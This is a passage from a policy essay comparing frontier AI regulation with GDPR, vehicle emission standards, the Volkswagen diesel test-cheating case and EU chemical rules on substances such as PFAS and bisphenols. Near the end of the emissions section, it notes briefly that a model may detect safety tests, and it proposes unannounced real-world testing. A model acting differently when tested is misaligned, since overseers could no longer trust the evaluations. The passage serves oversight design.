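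The setting in the top row is the best candidate for a protection that spread. OpenAI could have offered it only in Europe at little cost, yet it launched the setting worldwide three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. But Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of earlier work and not from the Italian ban. The timing alone doesn't show that the ban prompted the setting, and her denial doesn't rule it out, because companies have reasons to deny that a regulator made them act.

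OpenAI did not retrain the model to return to Italy. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements about a person, only delete the information. The changes were notices, forms and settings around the same model, and the company could decide separately who would get each one. The four-week block also showed that OpenAI could withdraw from one country and keep operating elsewhere, as other developers later did when they delayed European launches.

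### The unfinished repair of consent rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It would let people answer a cookie banner with one click and save their cookie preferences in their browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Websites would have to respect those saved preferences, so most people would need to choose only once.

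The Council, which represents the EU's governments, removed the signal from its draft in June 2026. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that Google was central to the lobbying against it. The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under that position, websites would no longer need consent for six purposes, including measuring advertisements that depend only on the page a person is reading. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

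None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. Germany and France had opposed the browser signal because they feared it would harm European businesses. Millions of people see the banners' faults every day, and researchers had measured them by early 2020, but the rules are still the same in December 2026.

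The Council's text also addresses the issue disputed in Italy. Rudl reports that it would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest" and people can object. OpenAI chose the same legal ground in 2023. If the Parliament agrees, the EU will have moved its rule closer to the practice that one of its regulators had questioned.

### What carries over to frontier models

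The GDPR's record supports the prediction that companies will limit protections to the places that require them when doing so is cheap. Websites limited deletion rights to Europeans, and a frontier developer could limit a filter in the same way. Changes to training are harder to limit by region, but the rebound in trackers outside Europe suggests that even an improvement that reaches everyone may not last.

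Customer demand is likely to improve AI safety less than it improved privacy. Users of a dating site benefit when it keeps their information private, but a filter against biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers.

The exit of small apps after the GDPR is weak evidence that frontier rules will drive out small developers, because the GDPR applies to a two-person app studio as well as to Google, whereas the state laws spare smaller developers most of their duties. Uneven enforcement may also be less of a problem than under the GDPR, because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while each country has its own data protection authority.

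The biggest difference between the GDPR and an AI safety rule is how easily researchers can measure the effect. Tracking happens constantly, and anyone who opens a web page can record it, so Peukert and colleagues could detect a change of 2.2%. Catastrophes are rare. Suppose a rule halves the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one rises from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰), so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the rule worked.

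Researchers could still use the design of the ten-country study to measure spread. They could send the same dangerous requests to a model from accounts in Europe, America and elsewhere, and compare how often its filters block them. A large gap would show that the developer reserves its stronger safeguards for the strict market. Equal results wouldn't explain why the developer treats everyone alike, and the method can't test security or internal deployment, which outsiders can't observe from an account.

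## What vehicle emission standards cut and what they let rise

Vehicle standards are a better test than the GDPR of whether a strict rule reduces the harm it targets, because engineers can measure car exhaust, while nobody can count the identity thefts that the GDPR prevented. California's standards helped to clean the air in Los Angeles. In Europe, climate policy and fuel taxes greatly increased the number of diesel cars, which emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles.

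### California's permission to be stricter

California wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards in the 1960s. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, which spared carmakers a patchwork of rules, but California's delegation negotiated an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for any state that had exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California did.

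The EPA can refuse a waiver on three grounds: California was arbitrary in judging its standards protective enough, the state doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or they are inconsistent with the federal provision on vehicle emissions, which takes account of feasibility, cost and lead time. California has received more than 100 waivers since 1967. The EPA has refused only one request, in 2008, and withdrawn only one waiver, in 2019, both concerning greenhouse gases. The Biden administration restored the withdrawn waiver in 2022.

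California's standards have to be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so they needn't be as strict on every pollutant. Congress chose this wording in 1977 so that California could accept a laxer limit on carbon monoxide and set a stricter one on NOx, which worried the state most because of smog. The law let California decide which pollutants mattered most.

Other states can't write their own standards, but they may copy California's if the copy is identical and carmakers get at least two years' notice. The EPA (2024) describes the result as two programmes for the whole country, one federal and one Californian. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had copied at least some of California's standards. By California's estimate, they and California together accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles.

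When other states copy California's rule, carmakers also have more reason to build only the cleaner version. Suppose that Americans buy 15 million new cars a year and that keeping a second, dirtier version costs the industry $900 million a year (both figures are invented). California alone has about 11% of the market, according to Autobody News' *Trump Blocks California’s 2035 Gas Car Ban Amid Legal Clash*. If no other state copied its rule, 13.35 million cars would go to lax states, and carmakers would sell the clean version everywhere only if it cost them less than $67 extra per car (*F*/*q* in the formula for spread). With the states that do copy it, only about 9 million cars go to lax states, and the limit rises to about $100.

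For a long time carmakers built separate "California cars" and "49-state cars", so the extra cost was evidently above the limit. New technology often reached Californians first. Volvo introduced the modern three-way catalytic converter, which removes three kinds of pollutant at once, on cars for California in the 1977 model year. In the 1990s several northeastern states prepared to copy California's newer limits, and carmakers then agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide by the 2001 model year. The strict rule became nearly a national default only after other states' moves to copy it had made building two versions unattractive.

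### Why the air got cleaner

In 2012 Carsten Warneke and colleagues reported that volatile organic compounds, the vapours from fuel and exhaust that help form smog, had fallen about fiftyfold in Los Angeles air since 1960. Fuel sales roughly tripled over the same period, so the compounds fell about 150-fold per litre of fuel. Ozone, the main gas in smog, fell much less, and the region still exceeds the federal limit.

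California's rules were one cause of the improvement, along with stricter federal standards, cleaner fuel and local regulation of factories. But the federal standards often followed California's, and no other explanation accounts for so large a fall while people were driving so much more. Among the older fields, this is the strongest evidence that the strictest rule raises safety.

Vehicle emission standards worked partly because the harm was easy to measure. Chemists had shown in the 1950s that sunlight turns exhaust gases into smog, and inspectors could measure those gases both at the tailpipe and in the air. Someone would eventually notice if cars passed the test while the air stayed dirty.

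Carmakers could also comply by fitting a catalytic converter, which drivers barely noticed. It sits under the car and costs little compared with the car itself, so carmakers did not have to persuade anyone to drive less or buy a different kind of vehicle. Lead ruins the converters, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Children then breathed in less lead, even if engineers had only meant to reduce smog. In the model of risks A and B, γ was negative, meaning that work on one hazard reduced another.

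Finally, California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, had its own laboratories and engineers. It tightened the limits repeatedly and could bar a carmaker from selling a model in the state. Its technical staff later played a major part in the Volkswagen case.

These standards did little to reduce carbon dioxide, which catalytic converters don't remove. In 2002, California passed the country's first law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars, more than forty years after it began working on smog.

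### How Europe came to drive diesels

In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed that target, and the EU then set a binding one of 130 grams for 2015. A diesel engine burns less fuel than a comparable petrol engine, so selling more diesels was a convenient way to lower the average. Most European governments also taxed diesel less than petrol, which gave buyers a reason to choose diesel cars.

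But diesels tend to emit more NOx. Their exhaust contains spare oxygen, which stops a three-way converter from removing NOx, so carmakers need extra equipment. Some engine settings that reduce NOx also increase fuel use. With carbon dioxide as risk A and NOx as risk B, γ was positive because of engine chemistry, not because the same engineers had to work on both.

The table shows the approximate diesel share of new cars and the NOx limits for new types of car, in grams per kilometre. The diesel shares are for western Europe up to 2015 and for the EU afterwards.

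| Year | Diesel share | NOx limit, diesel | NOx limit, petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 14% | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| 2000 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2005 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2011 | 56% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2015 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 2020 | 28% | 0.08, with an on-road test | 0.06, with an on-road test |
| 2024 | 12% | 0.08, with an on-road test | 0.06, with an on-road test |

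Until 2014, European rules allowed diesel cars about three times as much NOx as petrol cars. The American limit at the time was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.04 grams per kilometre) for both fuels. Fuel taxes and better engines had started raising diesel's share before the 1998 promise, so carbon dioxide targets can't explain the whole shift.

*NOX emissions from heavy-duty and light-duty diesel vehicles in the EU* (2016), a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, reports that Europeans bought more than 8.8 million diesel vehicles in 2014. That was more than buyers in China, India and all of the Americas combined.

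The limit for diesels fell by 84% between 2000 and 2014, but carmakers had to meet it only in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. Carmakers knew the pattern in advance, and it involved very gentle acceleration. They could also choose which EU country's authority approved a model, and that approval was valid throughout the EU. An authority that tested more strictly than the others risked losing work to them, which is the race to the bottom that Vogel had argued against, within the EU market.

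Regulators therefore treated NOx as a named risk throughout and tightened its numerical limit several times. This did little to control NOx because the test was so easy to satisfy. Europe's diesel problem was as much a case of Goodhart's law as of displacement.

### What the road tests found

The ICCT hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars in the United States, where emission limits were stricter than in Europe. The ICCT expected these cars to be cleaner than European diesels and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments on three cars and drove them on routes covering typical American driving conditions, including big-city traffic.

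In road tests of three diesel cars, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to West Virginia University's news site, WVU Today (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so a diesel could meet the standard on the road.

These multiples depend on the limit as well as the car. The dirtier Volkswagen emitted roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, which is 15 to 35 times the American limit but about four to eight times the laxer European limit for diesels sold in 2011.

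Some gap between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Dan Carder, who directs the university's engine research centre, told WVU Today (2017) that an average three to four times higher on the road would not surprise him. He also pointed out that the United States had no on-road standard for cars, so even there a regulator could not simply fail a car for its emissions in traffic.

When the California Air Resources Board and the EPA followed up the findings, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update. The board's engineers kept testing and found that the update had fixed little. After the regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models, the company admitted that its software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls down at other times. The EPA announced the violation in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most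 of them in Europe, and routine American checks had missed it for years.

Volkswagen's fraud was only part of the problem. The ICCT (2014) had analysed road tests of 15 recent diesel cars from several makers, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and found that they emitted on average about seven times Europe's newest limit. Carmakers could produce much of this gap without a hidden program by designing cars for the test's narrow conditions.

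European rules for trucks already included checks on the road. The ICCT's 2016 briefing put new trucks at about 210 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and new diesel cars at about 500, although a truck burns several times as much fuel. Engineers evidently knew how to clean diesel exhaust, but carmakers had less reason to do it than truck makers did.

### The deaths and the missing climate benefit

*Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel-related NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller, Minjares and colleagues, 2017) estimates that excess diesel NOx contributed to about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. "Excess" means the amount vehicles emitted on the road above what the limits allowed. The study covered 11 markets with about 80% of the world's diesel vehicle sales. Its estimate combines road measurements, a model of how NOx turns into ozone and fine particles, and medical research on how those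 pollutants affect people.

Diesel cars and vans emitted 2.3 times their limits on average, and heavy vehicles 1.45 times, according to the ICCT's press release (2017). The excess emissions caused about 11,400 deaths in the EU, some 6,800 of them from cars and vans. In the United States they caused only 1,100 deaths, with heavy vehicles responsible for ten times as many as cars. Few Americans drive diesel cars, so even a serious fraud there harmed far fewer people.

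Europe might have accepted some of this harm in exchange for a large cut in carbon dioxide, but carmakers gamed the carbon dioxide test too. In a 2021 article on the European car market from 1998 to 2011, the economist Mathias Reynaert concluded that less than half of the official improvement under the binding carbon dioxide standard was real. The rest came from gaming, such as preparing cars specially for the laboratory.

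A rough calculation over a longer period gives a similar answer. New cars' official emissions fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, or 29%. Drivers' fuel records suggest that actual emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015:

170 × 1.09 ≈ 185

120 × 1.42 ≈ 170

Emissions on the road therefore fell by only about 8%. In the terms *N* and *U*, the harm from carbon dioxide fell by much less than officials reported, while the diesels that helped lower the official figure added to the harm from NOx. The policy's results were thus much worse for Europeans than the official figures implied, though whether it did more harm than good overall depends on how one values a tonne of carbon dioxide against damage to people's lungs.

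### Taking the test onto the road

The EU already had a working group on road tests when the Volkswagen scandal broke. Carmakers and other interested parties took part, and some supplied the data for the ICCT's 2014 analysis. The group's test, Real Driving Emissions, uses the same kind of instrument as the West Virginia team did. A driver takes the car through ordinary traffic in a city, in the countryside and on a motorway, and the speeds differ each time.

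The test became binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. From 2020 the EU allowed new types only 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. Officially, the margin allowed for measurement error and the difficulty of adapting quickly, but critics called it permission to break the limit.

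Even with that margin, diesels approved under the road test emit well under half as much NOx as those sold just before it, according to roadside measurements in European cities. The limit had stayed at 80 milligrams, so most of the improvement came from checking it properly. Buyers were also turning away from diesel by then, partly because of the scandal and new city restrictions on older diesels.

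European researchers had reported the gap by 2011, but the test did not become binding until 2017. Carmakers sold tens of millions of diesels in between, and many of those cars are still on the road.

### What other countries copied

Many governments adopted Europe's limits in stages, usually several years later. China and India are the largest examples, and both copied the weak laboratory test along with the limits. India lowered the test's top speed from 120 to 90 kilometres an hour to suit its roads at the time, which made the test even easier to pass.

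China had few diesel cars, so the weak car test did less damage there than in Europe. India had many more. Both countries have since copied the fix too, and on-road limits became binding in both in 2023, six years after they first applied in Europe. A country that copies a rule may therefore have to wait for the original lawmaker to find and fix the rule's faults, unless it has researchers who can find them first.

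Copying Europe's standards still had large benefits, especially for trucks. Anenberg and colleagues found that heavy vehicles caused most of the excess emissions in nearly every market. They estimated that even stricter standards, properly enforced, could prevent about 174,000 early deaths in 2040, and that countries could get most of this benefit by adopting Europe's latest truck standard if they hadn't already. Europe's test for trucks was much better than its bad test for cars, so a government that copied neither would have lost more than it gained.

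### How California lost its permission

California's stricter rules had a weak legal basis because they depended on EPA waivers. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions cancelling three waivers granted under President Biden (White House, *Congressional Bills H.J. Res. 87, H.J. Res. 88, H.J. Res. 89*, 2025). The resolutions blocked California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, its quotas for zero-emission trucks and its stricter NOx limits for heavy vehicles. California and ten other states sued the same day (Fortune, 2025).

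Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. California argues that a waiver is not a regulation. The Senate voted even though the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had agreed with that view, and so had the Senate's parliamentarian, according to Autobody News.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, one of them from 2009. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked this on 2 September and ordered the agency to restore the earlier position as far as it could. A successful repeal would have indefinitely barred California from regulating tailpipe emissions, and a later president could not easily have restored its power, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). The administration appealed. *Republicans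 ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that by November the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote, but senior Republicans were asking the appeals court to overturn Howell's decision. The lawsuit over the 2025 resolutions was still pending.

The federal government has also withdrawn its own climate rules for vehicles. On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which those rules depended. Its *Final Rule* (2026) repeals every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks and ends manufacturers' duty to measure and report these emissions. Limits on traditional pollutants such as NOx remain. A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the decision in March, and the case was still undecided on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court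 Tests*).

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's strict standards. In June 2026 manufacturers also urged a court not to restore the federal ones, warning that they might have to restrict sales of petrol cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). This doesn't fit the idea that companies which have adapted to a strict rule will want to keep it. The reason may be that a quota for electric cars, unlike a requirement to fit catalytic converters, is hard to meet unless customers want to buy them. Once a rule has lapsed, companies also adapt their plans to its absence, which gives them a reason to oppose its return.

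A government can weaken an emission standard without changing its numeric limit. Diesel trucks inject a fluid into the exhaust to remove NOx, and many lose engine power if the tank runs dry. In July 2026 the EPA proposed changes to the rule for new trucks that would keep the NOx limit, as Guillén and Anchondo (2026) reported in *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*. But the proposal would also end the loss of power, which eight environmental groups call the main mechanism for ensuring compliance in the NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They estimate that a truck without the fluid can emit up to 100 times as much NOx, and that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without it, the fleet's total emissions through 2055 would rise by as much as 38%. These are opponents' figures, but the groups say the EPA had not published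 its own estimate. Clark (2026) reported in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that the rule was still not final in mid-November.

California's standards became influential because Congress allowed the state to set stricter rules and allowed other states to copy them. The copies are valid only while California has a waiver for the original, so when Congress cancelled one waiver in a single vote, the rule ended in California and every state that had copied it, which together make up about 40% of the new car market. Some of the benefits are harder to reverse. American cars will keep their catalytic converters, and the limits on traditional pollutants that made them necessary are still in federal law.

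Most safety tests of frontier models resemble the old laboratory cycle. A developer runs a fixed set of dangerous questions or simulated tasks before release and often knows in advance how it will score the answers, and the model may be able to detect the test. The equivalent of an on-road test would measure the product people use, with its filters and tools switched on. Independent testers could send varied, unannounced requests from ordinary accounts and, with protections for users' privacy, check a random sample of real agents' work for dangerous actions. A regulator could then set a maximum gap between the results before and after release, as the EU did for diesels. This would work best for frequent failures, such as filters that let dangerous requests through, since a sample of ordinary use is unlikely to include a catastrophe.

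## What chemical regulation removed and what replaced it

European carmakers lowered one pollutant by selling engines that emitted more of another. In the chemical industry, the swap can be more direct, with a company replacing a banned molecule with a similar one that isn't listed in any law. The EU's REACH law requires companies to supply safety data on most substances they sell in quantity, while another EU law, RoHS, bans a short list of hazardous substances from electrical goods.

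### How REACH and RoHS work

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) took effect in June 2007. Until then, about 100,000 substances already on the European market in 1981 could stay there without systematic safety tests. A government that wanted to remove one had to gather most of the evidence itself.

Under REACH's "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration must describe the substance's properties, uses and hazards, and the number of required tests grows with the tonnage. At ten tonnes a year or more, the company must also assess the risks and explain how users can control them.

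ECHA checks some of the files for gaps. A substance that, for example, causes cancer or builds up in the body without breaking down can go on a list of about 250 "substances of very high concern". Anyone who supplies a product containing more than 0.1% of a listed substance must tell business customers, and consumers who ask. The European Commission can also require companies to get permission for each use, or restrict the substance by limiting or banning it across the EU, including in imported goods.

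At this last step, much of the burden shifts back to the authorities. A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, has to prepare the case for a restriction. One ECHA committee then assesses the risks and another assesses the economic effects.

The EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances directive (RoHS) has restricted six substances in new electrical equipment since July 2006: lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of brominated flame retardants. In 2019 the EU added four phthalates, which soften plastic. Each uniform material in a product, such as the solder or a cable's coating, may contain at most 0.1% of a listed substance, or 0.01% for cadmium. The Commission grants temporary exemptions where no good replacement exists. RoHS requires manufacturers to show that their products stay within these limits, but not to find out whether anything else in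 them is dangerous.

### How the two laws spread

Electronics companies had good reasons to follow RoHS everywhere. Traditional solder was more than a third lead and melted at 183°C, while common lead-free solders melt at about 217°C. A factory that used both would need separate production lines and stocks of parts, so *F*, the cost of keeping a second version, was high. Component makers sell the same parts to assemblers worldwide, and many stopped making the leaded versions. In 2007 Steve Jobs wrote that all Apple products worldwide complied with RoHS.

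The change also affected buyers who didn't want it. RoHS does not cover military equipment or aircraft, whose manufacturers often preferred leaded parts because pure tin can grow tiny metal "whiskers" that cause short circuits. These manufacturers then struggled to find leaded parts because the consumer market had switched to lead-free ones.

Governments followed, some with weaker rules. China made manufacturers disclose the six substances from 2007, but it applied binding limits to a list of products only in 2019. Since 2007 California has banned the sale of certain devices with screens if the European directive would ban them because of their heavy metals.

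REACH spread more through requests for information about what products contain. If a European carmaker must know whether a seat contains a listed substance, it asks its supplier, who asks other suppliers, until a factory in Ohio that has never exported anything has to answer. The factory may change only its paperwork, but some customers will refuse a part once they learn what is in it.

South Korea passed the best-known copy, often called K-REACH, in 2013. At first it required registration of only 510 existing substances, and it later extended the duty in stages to all those above a tonne a year. Although the form of the law came largely from Europe, the demand for it was partly domestic. In 2011 doctors had linked fatal lung disease to a household humidifier disinfectant, which its makers had sold without testing the effects of inhaling it.

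In the United States, exporters changed more than the law did. An American manufacturer can have a European representative register its substance with ECHA and go on selling it at home without giving the EPA the same file. ECHA publishes summaries of the studies, so American regulators can read those. Under the original 1976 chemicals law, the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in about forty years. Congress strengthened that law in 2016, partly because companies disliked the growing number of state bans. The EPA can now order tests more easily and must work through existing chemicals, but Congress didn't adopt REACH's central requirement that companies supply a basic set of safety data for everything they already sell.

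### What declined in products and in people

RoHS removed most of the lead from the solder in mainstream electronics, but compliance is much worse among cheap goods. In a joint project that ECHA reported in 2023, national inspectors checked more than 2,400 consumer products and found that 18% broke EU chemical rules. Among electrical devices such as chargers, cables and headphones, 52% did, mostly because of lead in solder and phthalates in soft plastic. Inspectors tend to choose products they suspect, so the share of all products that break the rules is probably lower.

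Researchers have also measured declines in people. After California restricted some brominated flame retardants from a family that RoHS also bans, Zota and colleagues (2013) tested pregnant women in San Francisco. The women had about two-thirds less of these chemicals in their blood than a similar group three years earlier.

The longest series of American blood measurements covers PFOS and PFOA, two chemicals that companies used in stain-proof fabrics, firefighting foam and non-stick coatings. Average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% for PFOS and more than 70% for PFOA between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. The manufacturer 3M decided in 2000 to stop making PFOS, and in 2006 eight companies agreed with the EPA to eliminate PFOA by 2015, so European law accounts for little of the decline.

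So once a society has named a chemical, it can largely get rid of it by law or agreement. In the terms used for frontier models, *N* falls. The effect on total harm depends on what companies use instead.

### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

*Regrettable substitution* means replacing a restricted hazard with an unrestricted one that proves similarly harmful. The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), which hardens plastics and develops the print on till receipts, but also weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. The EU banned BPA from baby bottles in 2011 and almost eliminated it from receipt paper in January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) found that sales of paper made with bisphenol S (BPS), a molecule of nearly the same shape, roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019 as producers prepared for the limit.

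In a systematic review, *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), Rochester and Bolden compared the hormonal activity of BPA and two of its substitutes, bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), across 32 studies. In tests on cells, BPS had on average 0.32 times the estrogenic strength of BPA, with results from 0.01 to 0.90, and BPF was about as strong as BPA. The researchers concluded that both substitutes were hormonally active in much the same way as BPA.

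BPS suggests that a substitute can look safer in one test and be worse in use. Its estrogenic potency averaged 0.32 times that of BPA in tests on cells, but those tests don't measure how much of the chemical gets into the blood. Gayrard and colleagues (2020) gave both chemicals to pigs by mouth. The pigs inactivated nearly all the BPA before it could circulate, and their exposure to active BPS was about 250 times higher than to active BPA. If both figures held for people, a swallowed dose of BPS would have about 80 times the estrogenic effect of the same dose of BPA (0.32 × 250). This is a crude estimate, and BPS compares better in receipts because it passes through skin less easily than BPA.

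About 90% of Americans tested in 2013 and 2014 had BPS, a substitute for BPA, in their urine. No federal law restricted BPA in receipts at the time, but demand for products labelled "BPA-free" was enough to give manufacturers a reason to switch. The EU limited BPA in receipts in 2020 and listed BPS as a substance of very high concern in 2023. Switzerland had restricted both chemicals in receipts in 2020, so regulators could have foreseen that manufacturers would replace BPA with BPS.

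### PFOA and its relatives

PFOA belongs to the *PFAS*, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. It has a chain of eight carbon atoms, and manufacturers used it to make PTFE, the non-stick material sold as Teflon. As the 2015 deadline for eliminating PFOA approached, DuPont switched its factories to GenX, which does the same job but has six carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in its chain.

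By 2016 researchers had reported GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, downstream of the plant that made it and upstream of Wilmington's water supply. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX of 3 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, compared with the 20 billionths it had set for PFOA in 2016. By those figures, the replacement was more dangerous than PFOA. The EPA has since concluded that PFOA is far more toxic than it had thought, and GenX leaves the body much faster, so the swap may have reduced harm, though nobody had established that when companies switched.

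The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies, reports in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) that restricting one PFAS often leads companies to replace it with another already on the market. A restriction takes about five years on average, and Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, notes that this gives manufacturers time to prepare the replacement.

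### Why a narrow ban rewards the closest relative

A manufacturer whose ingredient is banned wants a substitute that does the same job in the same machines. The more closely a substitute resembles the banned molecule, the cheaper it usually is to adopt and the more likely it is to share the hazard.

Let *d* measure how different the substitute is from the original, on a scale from 0 (almost identical) to 1 (completely different). Suppose switching costs *Kd* and the harm from the substitute is *H*(1 − *d*), where *H* is the harm from the original. A manufacturer that doesn't pay for the harm chooses the smallest *d* the law allows. A ban on a single molecule allows a *d* close to 0, while a ban on a whole group requires a larger one. The table shows the switching cost plus the remaining harm for two products, using invented numbers with *H* = 10 for both.

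| Product | No ban | Narrow ban (*d* = 0.1) | Group ban (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain jacket, *K* = 4 | 10 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Medical implant, *K* = 30 | 10 | 12 | 26 |

The narrow ban achieves almost nothing for the jacket. The group ban nearly halves the total, but it does great damage if it also covers the implant. In this simple model, a wider ban helps whenever *H* exceeds *K*, which is the argument for banning a whole group and exempting the uses that are hardest to replace.

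Not every substitution is regrettable. German researchers who test stored urine samples found that people's exposure to DEHP, a restricted phthalate, fell several-fold after the 1980s, while exposure to DINCH, a replacement, rose. DINCH does a similar job but so far appears to be less harmful.

A list of restricted chemicals can also favor untested ones. A chemical may be missing from the list because tests found it safe or because nobody has tested it. Both kinds are legal, and an untested chemical is often easier to find.

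### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

The EU has begun to regulate PFAS in larger groups. In 2026 it listed the long-chain acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms together as persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026). A manufacturer can no longer avoid the rule by adding a carbon atom to PFOA.

A much broader proposal, which Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted in January 2023, would cover the whole PFAS family. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026) puts the proposal's scope at around 14,000 substances. All of these substances, or their breakdown products, stay in the environment for a very long time. Scientists have linked some of them to cancer and infertility, but have hardly studied most of the others.

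Makers of PTFE and similar plastics object to this grouping, arguing that such large molecules can't enter cells and that treating them like PFOA makes no sense. Supporters reply that factories use and release smaller PFAS when they make these plastics, and that a persistent chemical is extremely hard to remove from groundwater if it later turns out to be toxic.

Restricting PFAS as a group should take far less time than restricting them in small batches. The auditors count more than 1,400 PFAS that companies make and use. If regulators restricted 20 at a time and each round took the average five years, they would need 350 years. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that ECHA's economic committee adopted its final opinion on the group proposal on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began. That is about as long as an average restriction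 of one substance takes, and the group proposal covers thousands.

None of this is law yet. According to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026), the Commission still has to draft the restriction for EU governments to consider, and the European Parliament and the Council then examine it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation.

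ECHA's two committees agree that the EU needs a broad PFAS restriction but differ on exemptions. The risk committee favors a full ban on scientific grounds, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. The economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions, because banning some uses would do society more harm than allowing them. The Commission has promised since 2020 to phase out PFAS except where their use is essential. It later defined an essential use as one that is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no acceptable alternative. A waterproof picnic blanket would probably fail this test and a heart valve might pass, but companies can argue over thousands of uses in between.

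*ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) counts more than 5,600 comments in the 2023 consultation and another 3,511 in 2026, about 600 of them from Japan. ECHA's committees evaluated PFAS manufacturing and 14 sectors in detail, but not eight others, including printing, seals, machinery and military equipment. FIPRA's *The universal PFAS restriction needs an evidence base to match its ambition* objects that the economic committee therefore can't tell whether the restriction would be proportionate in those eight sectors.

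The criticism is fair, and the committee largely conceded it in its draft opinion. The draft recommended a temporary exemption for every use in the eight sectors until someone evaluates them, so the universal restriction would begin with very large gaps. Elsewhere the committees were stricter than the five countries. They recommended removing or shortening many of the proposed exemptions, which could affect medicines and medical devices, according to Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026). The economic committee also doubted how well authorities could enforce the extra safety measures for exempted uses.

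Waiting for the broad rule has also held up other restrictions. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU has started no other new PFAS restriction since the 2023 proposal. Some countries have gone ahead alone, and Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing ‘forever chemicals’ sooner than EU* (2026) reports that Sweden plans to ban PFAS in everyday products before the EU does. Britain, by contrast, intends to align its chemical rules with those of its closest trading partners, especially the EU, by December 2028, so it may adopt the European decision soon after the EU makes it.

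### What producers put in their safety files

REACH was supposed to make such bans better informed, because producers would already have supplied the data. But the European Court of Auditors concluded that "no data, no market" has largely remained theory for PFAS. Most PFAS are not registered, as Huppe notes, and manufacturers don't always have to test them. PTFE, for example, is exempt from registration under REACH because it is a polymer.

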